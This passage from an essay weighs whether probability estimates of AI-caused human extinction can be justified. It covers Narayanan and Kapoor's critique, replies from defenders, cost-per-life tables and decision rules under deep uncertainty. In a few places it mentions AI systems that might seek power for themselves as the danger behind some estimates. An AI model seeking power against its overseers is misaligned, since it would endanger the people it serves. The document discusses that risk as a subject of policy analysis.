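| Misplaced humility | Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes says 5% to avoid sounding overconfident |
| Reasoning in several steps | In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination |
| Other biases | Films make AI disasters easy to imagine, while a habit of expecting tomorrow to be like today makes them seem unlikely |
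| Groupthink | A well-known person says 5%, and 5% becomes the moderate position |

Misplaced humility makes estimates too high. The chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years is about 1 in 14,000, so someone who answers 5% out of humility gives an estimate about 700 times too high. Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can make estimates too low, as Carlsmith's critics warned. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the contest, which multiplies to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked, so he is more likely to survive the next.

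The terrorism example suggests that even plentiful data might not help much. Researchers recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a regular pattern in which attacks were steadily rarer the more people they killed. Titotal extended that pattern to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years.

Titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends them by another seven. The pattern's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Extrapolations from the largest attack in the data using those two exponents give predictions for human extinction that differ by a factor of about 30 billion.

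Titotal agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that existential risk estimates are more likely to confuse people than inform them. But the estimates could confuse people without being too high, and this list gives little reason to think they are too high.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In the comments on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that carries the essay, one reader asked how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted policies that also do so if the risk is high.

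This is a good objection to their confidence about restrictions, which they don't defend in the 2024 essay but leave for a later one. It doesn't affect their main claim, since a number can be useless as a justification whether the true risk is high or low. But without a reliable number, their case against restrictions depends much more on the fifth step, which makes freedom the default when the evidence is inconclusive.

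Another reader, who put the risk from AI at perhaps 1 in 10,000, was still unhappy with the essay. Suppose we received reliable news that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years. We would have no past cases and little theory, but it would be absurd not to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* uses a similar example against the economist Tyler Cowen, and rejects the idea that death has only a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should assign doom a higher probability than might first appear.

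A third reader asked what governments should do if a large share of national security specialists put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons within the year at about 5%. That figure would also be a judgment about an event without close precedents, but few people would want a government to ignore it. If the fifth step rules out acting on specialists' judgments about AI, its defenders need to explain why it doesn't also rule out much of defence policy.

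A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus wrote a longer reply defending the use of probabilities for unique events. Like Ord, she objects that people can understand a word such as "negligible" very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions would increase the risk and that policies should suit a range of estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean.

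Her own example shows how numbers can make reasoning easier to check. She imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. The person's beliefs are inconsistent, and nobody could have noticed if they had said only that they would become "more concerned".

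She also points to Metaculus's forecasts of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were publishing contradictory predictions. This is impressive, but it is weak support for forecasts of extinction, because countries had invaded their neighbours many times before and the question was settled within months. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that judgment can work well for geopolitics.

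One of the essay's readers raised a problem that would remain even if the probabilities were accurate. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids, it can compare the risk with and without an attempt to deflect them. For climate change, it can estimate what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway, in order to sell them. A forecaster who gives 10% may be assuming a lot of safety work or very little. Unless policymakers know which, they can't tell how much another safety programme would reduce the risk.

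### Better methods and harder work

Existential risk researchers had already made some of the same complaints. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on such risks. They found that 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source that discussed AI.

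They rated ten methods informally on four criteria. Here are the results for five of them.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaging opinions in a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Training experts, questioning them carefully or having them discuss and revise their answers | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
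| Bayesian networks, which map how each event affects the chance of others | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model | High | High | Very low | High |

Ord's 10% falls under the first method and AI Impacts' medians under the second. Beard and colleagues recommended the third for AI, and FRI's tournament did something close to it two years later. The tournament recorded people's reasons much better than earlier surveys had, but the participants still disagreed.

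Beard and colleagues accept much of the argument that Narayanan and Kapoor later made about track records. They suggest that success at predicting short-term progress in AI might be some guide to skill at long-term forecasting, but see no obvious way to measure the connection. They still want probability estimates, because researchers have to set priorities and some measures reduce one risk while increasing another.

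Their review also found that two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, even though both used the same simple model. So the wide range of estimates for AI isn't unusual for catastrophic risks, although this is hardly a reason to trust the AI estimates.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied to the review. His summary, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, notes that the methods that give the best results are the hardest to use. He argues that analysts should first ask whether a decision depends on the number. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the probability. He adds that decision-makers are often more interested in the analysis behind a number than in the number.

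Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept a trade-off between quality and ease of use, but say that the field could easily improve on both. Their review recommends one easy improvement, which is to state confidence separately from likelihood, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Ord, for example, could have written "10%, low confidence", which would have given readers more information than "10%" alone.

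A study from RAND, an American research organisation, is the sort of analysis Baum has in mind. It examined how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that the study found significant obstacles to all three but couldn't rule extinction out. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study, calls numerical predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test. A government can use RAND's list of obstacles to decide what to protect without agreeing on a probability.

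But Baum's rule is least helpful for the most disputed policies. Restricting AI development has obvious downsides, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the risk. How to decide without a reliable number is a separate problem.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's later position

Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They write that the probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and that the other quantities in a cost-benefit calculation are just as uncertain. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations might even make a catastrophe more likely, because a failure at one of them would then matter more.

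They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but further research might settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. They don't consider nuclear war speculative, because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is.

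This distinction doesn't seem to help their case against using probabilities. The asteroid risk was speculative by their definition, yet astronomers had a well-supported probability for it. Nuclear war isn't speculative, but any estimate of its probability depends heavily on judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies for their robustness rather than on the basis of probabilities. A robust policy helps, or at least does no harm, even if the assumptions behind it are wrong. Many of their proposals meet this test, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They acknowledge that others, such as encouraging companies to release open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. That seems reasonable only if the danger from superintelligence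 is fairly low or governments would have time to react, so they too rely on a rough judgment of the risk.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) puts more weight on the drawbacks of intervention than earlier versions of the argument did. It says that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, falls on people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. It doesn't rule out precaution, but it recommends resilience as an alternative, for example by paying experts to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids.

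The 2026 essay doesn't discuss probabilities, but *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their work, still lists the 2024 essay among their foundational essays. The newer arguments would have some force even if someone found a reliable way to estimate the risk, because a high probability of harm doesn't show that a restriction would prevent it. But the 2026 essay is about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It doesn't consider AI systems that seek power for themselves, which was the main danger behind Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates.

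## Defenders' replies on acting under deep uncertainty

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a probability of AI catastrophe, governments and donors still have to decide what to do about AI, and doing nothing is one of the options. Defenders of the estimates say that any choice implies a probability, and that the case for action holds even if the estimates are very wrong. They also say that doubt about one's own reasoning is a reason to avoid very low estimates, and that waiting for evidence is dangerous when the harm can't be undone.

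### What a choice implies

Suppose a government could fund a $10 billion programme that cuts the risk of extinction from AI by a hundredth, for example from 10% to 9.9%. In recent years, American federal agencies assessing safety rules have valued preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million. At $10 million per death, the programme must prevent 1,000 deaths on average to be worth its cost. With 8 billion people alive, it does so if the initial risk is at least 1 in 80,000. A government that accepts these assumptions and still refuses to pay is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it never gives an estimate.

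This is a good reply to anyone who calls the risk unknowable and then treats it as zero. But a government that refuses the programme may not think the risk is low. It might put the risk at 10% and think the programme would achieve almost nothing.

Some common choices don't fit any single probability. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describe a well-known example with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Preferring it when red wins suggests they think the second urn has less than an even chance of producing red, and preferring it when black wins suggests they think the same about black. Those two chances must add up to 100%, so no probability explains both choices. These people dislike betting when they don't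 know the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

Greaves and MacAskill consider ambiguity aversion irrational. *Should you go with your best guess* disputes the arguments that people must have definite beliefs, or act as if they did, and suggests that some questions have no determinate answer. Someone who takes that view still needs a rule for choosing, and such rules can lead to quite different choices about AI.

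### The cost per life saved

The second reply is easiest to test with the $10 billion programme. The table is based on an assumed 8 billion deaths in the catastrophe and excludes future generations, so its results don't depend on longtermism.

| Estimate of the risk | Probability | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 8 million | $1,250 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | 304,000 | $33,000 |
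| Fodor | 0.05% | 40,000 | $250,000 |
| Fodor, as misprinted in the tournament report | 0.0005% | 400 | $25 million |
| Thorstad's answer to Carlsmith's questions | 0.00002% | 16 | $625 million |

The programme is a bargain by the American standard at the probabilities given by Ord and the superforecasters, and even at Fodor's once the misprint is corrected. It fails at the last two probabilities. At 0.38%, the American government could justify the programme by counting only American lives. The United States has about 340 million people, so the cost per American life would be roughly $770,000.

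The comparison with other charities is much closer. Thorstad told the podcast host Jacob Haimes in October 2025 that effective altruists had moved at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year towards AI safety and away from work that saves a life for about $5,000. The programme matches that price if the risk is 2.5%. At Ord's 10%, it costs far less per life than malaria nets, but at 0.38% it costs more than six times as much. At 1%, which Ord thinks would be enough to make AI a priority, it costs $12,500 per life.

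The difference between Ord's estimate and the superforecasters' hardly matters to a government deciding whether to fund the programme, but it could reverse the decision of a donor choosing between reducing AI risk and fighting malaria. Even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, a longtermist donor could still choose AI because they count future generations.

The table may understate the cost per life, because Ord's 10% includes catastrophes that many people survive, and many people alive today will have died of other causes before a disaster late in the century. It may also overstate the cost, because it leaves out smaller disasters. If the programme also cut the superforecasters' 2.13% risk of catastrophe by 1% of its value, and each disaster short of extinction killed a tenth of humanity, the cost at their estimates would fall from $33,000 to about $22,500 per life.

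### Whether the programme would work

The assumed 1% cut has even less support than the probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill more optimistically estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of AI catastrophes, but concede there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

If $10 billion cut the risk by only 0.01% of its value, every cost in the table would be 100 times higher. At a risk of 0.38%, the programme would cost $3.3 million per life saved and still pass the American test, but at Fodor's 0.05% it would cost $25 million and fail. The case for action can therefore hold despite a large error in the probability, but fail if the estimate of the programme's effect is also badly wrong.

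The programme could also make things worse, for instance by making AI more reliable, so that companies deploy it faster. Suppose it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 1% of its value and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average cut is 0.2%, so each life costs five times as much to save as it would if the 1% cut were certain. If the two chances are equal, the programme saves no lives on average, however high the risk is.

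Thorstad gave Pierson and Gibert an example of how people can misjudge the direction. By his account, Yudkowsky once feared that self-replicating nanotechnology would kill everyone, and founded an institute to build superintelligent AI as the only defence. Yudkowsky later believed that superintelligent AI would kill everyone unless people stopped it.

Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right for much of this work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. But it isn't enough to support a particular cost per life saved, because a programme only slightly more likely to help than to harm could have a very high cost per life saved.

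### Doubt about one's own reasoning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that when people estimate a risk, their final probability should account for the chance that their own assessment is mistaken, and that this chance often matters most when the risk looks very small. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the argument and call it reasonable.

Suppose a critic argues that the risk of AI catastrophe is one in a million, but allows a 1% chance that her argument is wrong. If it is wrong, she would put the risk at 1%. Her overall estimate should then be about one in 10,000, a hundred times her original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that her argument is wrong.

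The same reasoning has much less effect on high estimates. If Fodor gave Ord's 10% a one-in-ten chance of being right, he would have to raise his own estimate from 0.05% to about 1%. If Ord gave Fodor's figure the same chance, he would lower his from 10% to about 9%. Numbers like 0.00002% are therefore hard to defend, because anyone who gives one must be almost certain that their argument contains no serious mistake.

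However, the result depends on what the critic would believe if her argument failed. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument against an alien invasion next year shouldn't then put the chance at 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can be used to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, or what the risk would be if it were, so those two numbers are also guesses.

Thorstad would default to a low estimate. He argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that human extinction within a century is an extraordinary claim because species often last for millions of years and humans are unusually hard to kill. He says only one mammal species is known to have died out from a pandemic, a rat that lived on a single island.

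When Pierson and Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, Thorstad said he meant only that it was implausible, which brought the debate "mostly back to priors", or what people believed beforehand. This means that his low estimate also rests on judgment. The record of other species helps estimate the risk from diseases and asteroids, but not from a technology that no other species has faced.

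Pierson and Gibert also asked about someone in 1750 who predicted that millions of people would fly across the sky and that people would walk on the Moon. These predictions would have sounded absurd and had little evidence behind them, but they came true. The hosts granted that thousands of equally strange predictions would have been false. Thorstad replied that people searching for the few true ones can easily mistake false ones for them. He imagined a rich foundation in the Great Depression that stopped feeding people so it could help future generations. He thought it might well have missed the coming war and funded eugenics, which was popular among wealthy Americans.

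### The cost of waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to be useful. If a government wastes $10 billion on AI safety, it can stop the next year, but it can't try again if it prepares too late to prevent extinction. This asymmetry is a good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, but the harm from waiting depends on when the danger will arrive and what people can learn in the meantime.

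The tournament's superforecasters placed most of this century's extinction risk from AI after 2050, so by their estimates, waiting a few years to act would seem to add little risk. But AI has since improved faster than they expected. Safety research may also take years to produce anything useful, so it would have to start well before the danger arrives.

Waiting is also less attractive if it won't settle the argument. Even the answer to the best question from the 2023 debate would probably narrow the disagreement between the two sides very little by 2030, whereas astronomers tracking an asteroid can expect a few months of observations to be decisive.

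Greaves and MacAskill suggest that if no current project looks good enough, society could pay for research or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. They calculate that even a 90% chance of a government misusing the invested money over a century equals an annual risk of about 2%, which is less than the 7% or so that stocks and housing have historically returned each year. But the money would be useless against an AI catastrophe that happened before anyone spent it.

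The argument from irreversible harm favours cheap precautions and ones that a government can easily reverse. It gives less support to major restrictions on AI, because these may also do permanent harm. If a restriction delays a medicine by ten years, lifting the restriction later won't undo the deaths caused by the delay.

### Ranges of probability

Some philosophers think that when the evidence doesn't single out one probability, people should hold a range or set of probabilities, an approach called imprecise probability. Someone might consider every figure from Fodor's 0.05% to Ord's 10% reasonable and decline to choose between them. She then can't simply pick the option with the highest expected value, because that option may be different at each end of the range.

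In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) examines the maximality rule, under which a person with a set of probabilities prefers one option to another only if every probability in the set gives it a higher expected value. If the ranking depends on which probability is used, she has no preference and may choose either. Another rule compares options by their lowest expected value across the set.

A costly restriction on AI development shows how the rules differ. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion in lost output and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. At $10 million per life, that cost is equivalent to a million deaths, compared with 1,000 for the $10 billion programme.

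| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved by the programme | Expected lives saved by the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | 80 million |
| 0.38% | 304,000 | 3 million |
| 0.05% | 40,000 | 400,000 |

The programme's benefits exceed its costs at every probability, so the maximality rule favours it. The restriction's benefits exceed its costs at 10% and 0.38% but not at 0.05%, so the rule permits the government to impose it or not. Someone who says that a government should act only if every probability favours acting goes beyond the rule by making inaction the default. That position resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify restrictions to the public.

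Under the worst-probability rule, which probability is worst depends on what the government wants. If it cares about the total number of deaths, it should use 10%. It would expect 800 million deaths without the restriction, and 720 million plus a cost equivalent to another million with it, so it should restrict AI. If it wants to be sure that its own policy does some good, the worst probability is 0.05%. It would then expect the restriction to save 400,000 lives at a cost equivalent to a million, so it should not restrict AI. The programme passes both versions of the test.

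Greaves and MacAskill draw the same distinction when they discuss ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds. They argue that an altruist with this dislike should apply it to how the world turns out, not to her own contribution. They are replying to the common assumption that such a person should prefer malaria nets to AI safety because researchers have measured what nets achieve. Someone who will already receive $100 if the second urn produces a red ball might be offered a free $100 bet on black from either urn. Betting on the second urn would guarantee her $100, even though nobody knows the odds of either colour. In the same way, spending on a poorly understood danger can reduce the overall uncertainty about humanity's future.

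They are right that an altruist should care more about how many people die than about whether she personally made a difference. But if the government judges by total deaths, its decision depends on the most alarming probability in its range, so this cautious rule is sensible only if the range is. If the government added Soares's 77% to the range, it would have to plan around that figure and could justify almost any restriction it expected to work.

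The rules' verdicts also depend on whether a policy might raise the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions are likely to do so. If the government's range of possibilities includes one in which the restriction raises a 10% risk to 11%, the worst case becomes 880 million deaths instead of 800 million, and neither version of the worst-probability rule recommends the restriction. The maximality rule still permits either choice. If the programme might raise the risk by a relative 1%, neither version of the worst-probability rule recommends it, and the maximality rule no longer favours it.

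### Cluelessness

Mogensen argues that under the maximality rule, donors aren't required to choose the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation, even though the first was saving a young child's life for about $4,500 and the second spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. Saving a life has effects that continue for centuries, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. Mogensen illustrates this with a priest's story about a man who, as a boy, was said to have saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

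Distributing malaria nets might raise or lower the future population, and either change might be good or bad. If a donor's range of probabilities is wide enough to cover all these possibilities, malaria nets do better under some of those probabilities and granting wishes does better under others. Under the maximality rule, she has no reason to prefer either charity. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

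Mogensen doesn't claim that the problem is unsolvable, and most people will find it easier to believe that he made a mistake than that granting wishes is as good a choice as buying malaria nets. But the problem makes it harder to dismiss AI safety on the grounds that its effects are uncertain, since the long-run effects of nets are uncertain too. A donor who cares only about people alive today can avoid most of the difficulty, and the $5,000 comparison still holds for her.

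Greaves and MacAskill reply that unpredictable side effects plausibly cancel out on average, whereas AI safety work is more likely to have its intended effect than the opposite one. They also discuss a set of assumptions, including a 0.001% risk of AI catastrophe, under which such work would save only one life per $100,000, even counting future people. They consider this combination unreasonable and, less confidently, think it falls outside any reasonable range. Thorstad's estimate in response to Carlsmith was one-fiftieth of that 0.001%, although it covered only one kind of catastrophe, up to 2070.

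### How easily an estimate would move

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, argues that cluelessness can be described without ranges of probabilities. A person can give a best guess but call it fragile, meaning that a little more evidence or thought could change it a lot. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads gives a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, also says 50%. Ten heads in a row would barely change the first estimate but would greatly raise the second.

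Research is more valuable when an estimate is fragile. Suppose a donor with $10 billion thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is 5% and an 80% chance that it is close to zero. Her best guess is 1%, so she should buy malaria nets, which would save 2 million lives at $5,000 each. If the risk is really 5%, the AI programme would save 4 million. Learning the true risk before she spends the money would therefore save another 400,000 lives on average, as many as an extra $2 billion of nets would save. If research could not change her 1% estimate, it would have no value to her.

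Forecasters could easily report how far they expect further research to move their estimates. Ord, for example, might have said how far he expected a year of good research to move his 10%. Beard and colleagues make a similar recommendation, to state confidence separately from likelihood, but the expected change would more directly help a funder decide whether to pay for research. It would also have shown whether Ord expected developments like the arrival of language models to change his estimate.

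Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can have different implications for policymakers if one deserves more confidence. A forecast deserves more confidence when it has a sound basis in evidence and when reasonable opinions fall within a narrow range. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI forecasts do badly on both criteria. This is a good reason to look for policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, but low confidence in a 10% estimate doesn't make the risk any lower than 10%.

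### Whether 0.38% is too small to act on

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the reward for being right is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in parts of the AI safety community. If extinction would prevent an unimaginably large number of future lives, even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

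Some longtermist arguments do have this form. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* opens by quoting Bostrom, who estimated that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10 million billion lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Such a large future also requires the risk to fall, because humanity couldn't expect to last nearly long enough if the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century.

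In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether longtermism survives the difficulty of predicting the far future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, in one of his calculations a longtermist project is over 100 billion times as valuable as a conventional one. But part of that value may come from a scenario with a probability of only one in a million, in which humanity settles the stars and the average star supports 10 trillion trillion lives. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the challenge if one is willing to rely on such small probabilities, but may not otherwise.

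Greaves and MacAskill agree that relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs is one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. In their example, someone must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people on average, but most people would refuse it. However, a rule that ignores small probabilities needs a cutoff, which creates a different problem. If each gamble in a series is very slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but has a far larger prize, someone who accepts the first and refuses the last must at some point turn down an enormous increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in the odds.

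If the risk of extinction is 0.38%, the comparison with Pascal doesn't fit the $10 billion programme. The programme would have about a 1 in 26,000 chance of preventing extinction, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that cyclists wear helmets for 35-mile rides, on which the risk of death is about one in a million. The benefit to people alive today would also be enough to justify the programme's cost to a government. If the risk is Thorstad's 0.00002%, the chance of preventing extinction would be 1 in 500 million, and the comparison would be fair because only a vast number of future lives could justify the money.

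The case is less clear for a private donor. Someone who gives $10,000 towards the programme has about a 1 in 26 billion chance of preventing extinction, if the effect is proportional to the amount given. Greaves and MacAskill concede that few ordinary decisions rely on odds like these, but suspect that people's intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable. A donor can also think of the gift as a share in a joint project, as a voter might think of a vote.

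The other worry is that the 0.38% figure rests on too little evidence. Estimates of cyclists' risk come from accident records, while the superforecasters' figure is the median of judgments that differed by a factor of billions. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that governments and oil companies planning 50 to 100 years ahead often don't rely on probabilities at all. One method they use is info-gap decision theory, which measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan stops being acceptable.

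By that test, how much support a probability needs depends on how it will be used. If the programme and the restriction both worked as assumed, the programme would still be worthwhile even if the superforecasters' estimate were 300 times too high, but the restriction would stop being worthwhile if the estimate were a little more than three times too high. The tournament's results cannot rule out an error of that smaller size.
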